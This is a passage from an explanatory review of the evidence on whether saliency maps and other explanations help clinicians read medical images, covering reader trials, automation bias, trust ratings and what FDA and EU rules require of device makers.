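The best-known study of eye images is *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019). Ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic retinopathy on 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients, working unaided, with the model's grades, or with the grades and integrated gradients maps. The news site Ophthalmology 360 gives their accuracy for moderate or worse disease. An earlier summary of the research, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), covers nine of these ophthalmologists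 and 1,804 images. It gives their accuracy in choosing the exact grade on a five-step scale.

All the maps in this table came from real models.

| Readers' accuracy | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Brain MRI, neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 79% | 88% | 89% |
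| Exact grade, eyes with retinopathy | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |

In the first three rows, the map added 0.8 to 1.5 points after the prediction had added 2.9 to 9.

### The best results for the maps

The exact grades in the last row are the best evidence that a map can help readers more than a prediction alone. The model by itself correctly graded 57.5 per cent of the eyes with disease. Readers who saw only its grades did about as well, but readers who also saw maps did better, which they could not have done by copying the model. Taly and colleagues report that the maps added nothing in most cases, but helped when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, and in advanced disease with signs that readers often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

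The 4.6-point gain applies only to eyes with disease. A reader who starts choosing more severe grades will do better on diseased eyes and worse on healthy ones. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that accuracy fell for patients without retinopathy when readers had the model's help. If one patient in five had the disease, a loss of 1.15 points on healthy eyes would cancel the gain. Maps could encourage readers to see disease where there is none, because a rescaled map highlights something even in a healthy eye.

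*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports the highest accuracy with maps. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 per cent without Grad-CAM maps to 99.9 per cent with them. They also read about 25 per cent faster with the maps. The maps were unusually good, with a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91, so it is plausible that they helped.

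But the radiologists always read the images without maps first. By the second reading they had already seen every image, which would probably have made them faster and more accurate even without the maps. Having half of them start with the maps would have controlled for this. The study also had no condition in which they saw the prediction without a map. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* lacked this condition too. Its six intensive care doctors read each radiograph unaided and then immediately reread it with the software's maps.

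### Marks in the right place

Some researchers avoid the faults of saliency maps by showing clinicians marks that experts have drawn or checked. Their studies test the effect of a perfect map, so they don't measure how well Grad-CAM or any other method works in practice.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians eight chest radiographs with correct diagnostic advice. Some of the advice came with a mark on the radiograph showing where the condition was visible. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI system or a radiologist.

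In the six cases that could be analysed, the marks improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7 per cent. Radiologists improved by 3.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant, although the marks seemed to help them too on the hardest case. Doctors with less training in reading radiographs evidently gain more from being shown where to look.

The marks may help less when doctors think they come from a machine. In Gaube and colleagues' statistical model, a mark multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the advice was labelled as a radiologist's, and by about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) when it was labelled as AI. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

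The advice in this study was never wrong, so the study could not show whether marks make doctors too trusting. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested this in *Care to Explain?* (2024) by showing 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI tool. The advice was right for six radiographs and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation.

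| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

If a share $c$ of the advice is right, overall accuracy is

$$A = c\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

With $c = 0.75$, as in the trial, this gives 75.5 per cent for boxes and 70.5 per cent for example images. On these figures, boxes do better than example images whenever more than a quarter of the advice is right, as it should be with any usable tool. The trial had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes were better than no explanation.

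### When the prediction is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In the trial by Prinster and colleagues, physicians who saw boxes accepted the advice more readily and after less thought than those who saw example images, whether it was right or wrong. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior researchers, warned in the RSNA release against relying "too much on whatever the computer tells us". However, the physicians never recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some of their errors on the two misleading cases may have occurred because the radiographs were difficult.

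Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, so their trial is a better test of whether clinicians notice when a model is relying on the wrong thing. Predictions from the deliberately biased models lowered accuracy from the baseline of 73.0 per cent by 11.3 percentage points without maps and by 9.1 points with them. The estimated benefit of the maps was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps might have lowered accuracy slightly further, or they might have restored more than half of what was lost.

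These maps gave the clinicians a chance to notice the model's fault, but they would have had to infer a lot from a highlighted area. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older, and the explanations highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A clinician would have had to see that the map highlighted bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. The trial's participants were not radiologists, who might have done better, but the radiologists studied by Gandomkar and colleagues seldom agreed on what a map was highlighting.

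The estimates still slightly favour showing the maps. Suppose a model behaves like the standard one in some cases and like the biased one in the rest. Without maps, clinicians would match their unaided accuracy if the model behaved like the standard one in about 80 per cent of cases, because the gain (0.80 × 2.9) would roughly equal the loss (0.20 × 11.3). With maps, they would match it at about 67 per cent. Neither of the differences behind this comparison is statistically convincing, but there was no sign in the trial that maps made automation bias worse in these clinicians.

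Only 6 of the 51 studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86 per cent of the cases that researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

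Both successful studies used explanations designed to make readers think more carefully. One used "frictional" AI, which makes advice harder to accept immediately, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like the two sides in a court case. An ordinary saliency map presents only the case for the predicted disease.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 people, mostly physicians, with a few medical students. It compared eight kinds of explanation for diagnoses from chest radiographs, including saliency maps, boxes, written reports and chatbots. Half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. The saliency map led to the most false diagnoses, and even the best-rated explanation, a box with a report, led to 32 per cent false and 20 per cent partly false ones. But participants saw only one right and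 one wrong diagnosis for each kind of explanation, so a single difficult radiograph could have put the saliency map last.

Developers could show the model's confidence instead of a map. Chapagai and colleagues found that confidence identified wrong predictions better than the maps did, but it can also mislead readers. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. Low confidence scores made them slower and more cautious, so a low score can be a useful warning. High scores increased their trust but also made them rely on the system too much, which lowered their accuracy. This overreliance can do harm when the system is confident but wrong.

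### Speed and confidence

Maps do not reliably save time. In the research on diabetic retinopathy, readers took longer overall with assistance than without it. They became faster with practice both with and without assistance, and Ophthalmology 360 reports that reading time fell most when they had both grades and maps. A short trial may therefore overstate how long readers would take with maps after months of use.

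Participants in the survey by Wagner and Schlippe thought saliency maps would slow them down. On a five-point scale for speeding up diagnosis, they rated the map 2.06, no explanation 2.64 and a box 3.36. These are opinions, since the survey did not report how long anyone took. The physicians studied by Prinster and colleagues did spend less time considering advice when it came with boxes than when it came with example images. This helps when the advice is right, but gives doctors less chance to catch the error when it is wrong.

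Doctors' confidence in their own diagnosis is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Assistance made the readers of retinal photographs more confident, even without maps. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, the marks improved accuracy but changed confidence by no more than about 0.10 points on a seven-point scale. Radiologists' confidence rose by 0.32 points when the label attributed the advice to AI instead of a human, although all the advice was correct under both labels.

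### Why trust is not evidence of reliability

Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, showed Grad-CAM maps for 150 images to three specialists in blood diseases, 50 images each. The specialists reported more trust in the prediction after seeing the map in 130 of the 150 evaluations (86.7 per cent).

The classifier was right for 135 of these images, so a specialist who trusted every prediction without looking at a map would have been right 90% of the time. The 15 wrong predictions are therefore a better test of whether the maps help. Trust fell for nine of them but stayed the same or rose for the other six. Mehmood and colleagues call these six cases false reassurance, which Ghassemi and colleagues had warned about.

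Even the nine falls in trust are weak evidence that the specialists noticed something wrong with the map. They answered the question about trust only after learning the true cell type, so they already knew the prediction was wrong. The nine falls also conflict with the overall results, which include a fall in trust for only 2 of the 150 images. No two specialists rated the same image, so nobody can check whether they would have agreed.

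A spread-out map was a possible warning that the prediction was wrong. On the full test set, maps for wrong predictions were much more spread out than maps for right ones, with a mean of 0.79 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 (fully concentrated) to 1 (even). But this measure had a correlation of −0.91 with the classifier's confidence score, which the specialists could see beside the map, so they could have got much the same warning from the score.

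Suppose a program ignored the classifier and coloured the nucleus of every cell. Specialists often identify cells by the nucleus, so the picture would look sensible and might well increase their trust in wrong predictions as much as in right ones. Something similar seems to have happened with guided backpropagation. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated it highly, although its maps had hardly changed in the original randomization test.

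Clinicians can also lose trust in a model because of how its maps look. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps for a muscle disease. They complained of "very broad and generic" highlights and of maps that marked the wrong areas. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. They had good reason to dislike the maps, but they could have reacted the same way to an accurate model with blurry maps.

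Most research on clinicians' reactions nevertheless relies on such ratings. Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, a much better record than explanations had in the six tests with wrong predictions. Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation has a similar weakness. In one of the reviewed studies, 27 ophthalmologists saw six types of AI explanation and often misjudged how well they understood them.

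## What evidence a medical device should have to give

Doctors' trust in a saliency map is poor evidence that it works, so the manufacturer should have to provide better evidence. For most medical devices, the manufacturer states what the device is for and which patients it is meant for, then has to show that it is reasonably safe and effective for that use. For AI software, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends testing on data not used in training, generally from several sites that did not supply the training data.

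A manufacturer can sell the same saliency map as an explanation of the classifier's score, a way to locate disease, or an aid that makes doctors more accurate. Each claim needs its own experiment. A map sold as an explanation has to pass a test of whether it reflects what the classifier used to produce the score, one sold to locate disease has to match expert annotations, and one sold as a reading aid has to make doctors more accurate in a trial than the prediction alone does.

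The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as quoted in *How AI should be used in radiology*, defines a device's intended purpose partly by its "promotional or sales materials or statements". A company that advertised a saliency map as showing why its software flagged a scan would therefore be making a claim about the device's purpose, even if the manual contained no such claim.

### Explanations in devices already on sale

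*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviews AI devices that the FDA cleared for sale between January 2016 and October 2023 to help doctors interpret medical images. The review found 140 clearances for 104 products. Of the products, 59 per cent were triage tools, which flag suspicious scans so that a doctor reads them sooner, and 19 per cent were detection tools, which mark suspicious areas on the image.

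The products most often offered no explanation, largely because triage tools do not mark the image. Marking a location was by far the most common kind of explanation. Five products described findings in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar cases from its training data.

These counts do not show how many doctors see saliency maps, because McNamara and colleagues put maps and bounding boxes in the same category. A box from a network trained on annotations is a prediction of where the finding is, and the manufacturer can measure its accuracy like that of any other prediction. A saliency map usually comes from a classifier that was never trained to locate findings, so the classifier's accuracy does not establish that the map is accurate. The counts also leave out about three years of newer devices.

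The core study the FDA requires for a triage tool tests the software without doctors. If a manufacturer added a saliency map to such a tool, doctors would see locations marked on the image, and the original study would not cover those locations.

### A framework from FDA researchers

In *Evaluating Explainability*, four FDA researchers (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) propose a way to test explanations before doctors rely on them. They describe four criteria and a scorecard on which a manufacturer would report the results, the intended users and the cases where the method is known to fail.

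| Criterion | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The map stays similar after a small change to the image | SSIM, IoU or pixel differences after added noise, rotation or a lower X-ray dose |
| Plausibility | The map matches an expert's view | IoU or rank correlation with expert annotations |
| Fidelity | The map reflects how the model reached its output | Randomizing weights, deleting features, or testing on a model whose workings are known |
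| Usefulness | The map helps the user do the task | Doctors work with and without it |

Researchers can test an explanation method's fidelity, also called faithfulness, by applying the method to a model with readable rules, such as a decision tree, and checking whether the explanation matches those rules. This avoids the problems of blanked images, but a method that passes could still fail on a deep network.

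Lago and colleagues applied the first three criteria to 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because software had generated the images, they knew exactly where each lesion was. The network had learned to detect lesions with a radius of 7 millimetres, and they tested it on 5-millimetre ones so that it would make some mistakes. They compared Eigen-CAM with Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network in turn and records how the prediction changes.

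Lowering the X-ray dose or rotating the image changed the maps noticeably, even though the network's accuracy was stable. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions much better than Eigen-CAM. It also did better on fidelity, partly because masking the area it highlighted made the network less accurate. Masking the area Eigen-CAM highlighted had little effect on accuracy, so the network probably did not depend much on that area.

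In one example, Lago and colleagues masked the brightest area of a map, and the prediction stayed the same but the new map looked very different. They treat this as a sign of higher fidelity because the map responded to the change. That is harder to accept, because by the logic of a deletion test the result suggests lower fidelity, since the network did not need the area that the map had ranked highest.

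Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and running studies with doctors only on methods that pass all three. This saves money because only the studies with doctors require new data. But this order could discard the maps a hospital most needs to see. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on the chest tube, a faithful map would highlight the tube, fail on plausibility, and never reach the fidelity test. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, a faithful map that highlights patient information in the background of an image, and they advise evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently. Testing fidelity before plausibility would make more sense for a map sold as an explanation.

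The framework has no pass marks, which Lago and colleagues think developers must justify separately for each application. They also did not test usefulness, which is the most expensive criterion. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues (75.9 against 77.4 per cent) at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need

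$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 12{,}500$$

independent readings, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The 226 clinicians who saw maps in that trial each had three such cases, which makes at most 678 readings. A manufacturer could manage with fewer if every doctor read the same cases both with and without maps, but proving a benefit of this size would still take a large study.

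### What journals ask

Medical journals have a checklist for research papers, though it does not apply to devices. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents an updated version with 44 items, developed with a panel of physicians, AI scientists, editors and statisticians. Under item 31, authors who use an explanation method should describe it, give its parameters and say how they validated it in the study.

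The item does not specify a test, so authors could meet it by reporting that a radiologist found a few of the maps convincing. The wording is especially loose given that the same update discourages the word "validation" as ambiguous.

Even a loose requirement would improve on past practice. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 490 deep-learning radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included some kind of explanation, and only one formally measured its quality.

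### Fixing the saliency method in advance

Elangovan and Ting found that how stable a network's maps appear depends on the saliency method, and they want manufacturers to name the method in their regulatory submissions. If a manufacturer won clearance with Grad-CAM and later switched to LayerCAM, doctors would see maps that no regulator had reviewed. They would therefore require new validation after a switch, and they want regulators to monitor whether devices in use still have the approved method.

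A submission could easily name its saliency method, but it would also have to state the layer and threshold used. Two products could both use Grad-CAM and highlight different regions because they computed their maps from different layers or cut them off at different thresholds.

Elangovan and Ting also want any paper that makes claims about the stability or faithfulness of explanations to test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. For a device, a second method is more helpful when the manufacturer makes a claim about the network, for instance that it relies on the lungs and not on scanner markings. If the claim is that the map is useful to doctors, the evidence has to come from the one method whose map they see. Elangovan and Ting would accept two methods that use gradients in different ways, but occlusion would be a more independent check.

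One proposal is for benchmarks to penalize networks whose stability scores vary a lot between saliency methods. A network whose maps were equally unstable under every method would not be penalized, so a benchmark would also have to report the average score.

Elangovan and Ting write that FDA guidance requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk, but the document they cite does not seem to support this. According to the FDA's summary, that document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), concerns changes that manufacturers plan to make to AI devices. The 2024 version states that it is nonbinding and that "should" means recommended, not required. Neither the summary nor the 2024 version's statement of scope mentions explainability. The 2024 version does endorse a White House blueprint whose five principles include "notice and explanation",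 but that endorsement does not require explanations in proportion to risk.

The guidance could still help with what Elangovan and Ting propose. A manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorized a plan that describes the change, the tests the changed device must pass, and the benefits and risks. A plan for retraining a classifier could include a test of its saliency maps. For example, the map's peak might have to stay in the same lobe of the lung in a stated share of test cases.

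Other US rules also do not require a saliency map. According to Durak and colleagues, the FDA regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device, whatever explanations the software offers. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles, also non-binding, that call for clear information about a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, where appropriate, about how its algorithm works.

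### European rules in late 2026

EU medical device law already applies to AI in medical devices. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that the Act applies alongside product laws such as those on medical devices. It also allows the European Commission to limit particular duties under the Act where a product law already provides equivalent protection.

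The high-risk duties do not yet apply to these products. Their new starting date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

From then on, as Durak and colleagues explain, providers will have to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They will also have to supply instructions that cover performance, limitations and human oversight. A manufacturer might offer a saliency map for this purpose, but a clear account of the device's accuracy for different groups of patients might serve it as well or better. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover medical devices, so patients cannot use it to demand a map.

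### Testing the claims against published results

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a pneumothorax classifier with XRAI maps and submits the results of Arun and colleagues as evidence.

| Claim about the map | Published result for XRAI | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| It locates a pneumothorax better than knowing where one usually occurs | AUPRC of 0.224, against 0.142 for the average of other patients' annotations | Yes, on average |
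| It locates a pneumothorax as well as software trained to do so | AUPRC of 0.224, against 0.404 for a network trained on outlines | No |
| It shows what the classifier relied on | Failed the randomization test | No |
| It stays the same after retraining | SSIM of 0.643 between two networks, against 0.631 between different images | No |
| It helps doctors | Not tested | No evidence |

The retraining result shows how much the choice of threshold matters, because a manufacturer could accurately report that XRAI had passed the lower one, 0.5.

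Grad-CAM would do better as an explanation and worse as a locator. It narrowly passed the randomization test for pneumothorax, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, changes in its maps were only weakly related to changes in the prediction. It did not locate pneumothorax significantly better than the averaged picture.

The claim that a map lets a doctor check an individual prediction would be especially hard to defend for either method. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes Saporta and colleagues saying that the maps are not yet reliable enough for this. Jin and colleagues tested a similar claim on brain tumour scans by separating the cases the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. They concluded that for all 16 methods, including Grad-CAM, a map's plausibility was not a reliable sign of whether the prediction was right.

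Even favourable results would not be enough for a real product, because they come from networks that researchers trained for their own experiments. The manufacturer would have to repeat the tests on its own classifier, using the same saliency method and settings that will produce the maps doctors see.

### Whether accuracy is enough

One objection to this testing is that patients benefit from correct diagnoses, not from explanations. If a manufacturer has shown that its classifier is accurate at many hospitals, it may not matter that the map is unfaithful or changes after an update. Elangovan and Ting discuss a version of this objection and reply that doctors need trustworthy explanations before they will adopt a system. They cite Ghassemi and colleagues in support, although Ghassemi and colleagues would rather base trust on validation than on explanations.

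Durak and colleagues give a better reason for looking beyond accuracy, which is that a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons. Some mammography models trained on images from one manufacturer's equipment learned features of that equipment and did worse on images from other manufacturers. However, testing on the other equipment would reveal this without a saliency map, and a map cannot replace such tests. *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer*, a review for surgeons, points out that a model with plausible explanations still needs external validity and a demonstrated benefit.

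The objection therefore seems right for a device that shows doctors only a prediction. It is much weaker when the device also shows a saliency map, because the map may change what the doctor decides, and a study of the classifier's accuracy does not measure that effect. A manufacturer that cannot provide evidence for the map could still sell the classifier without the map.
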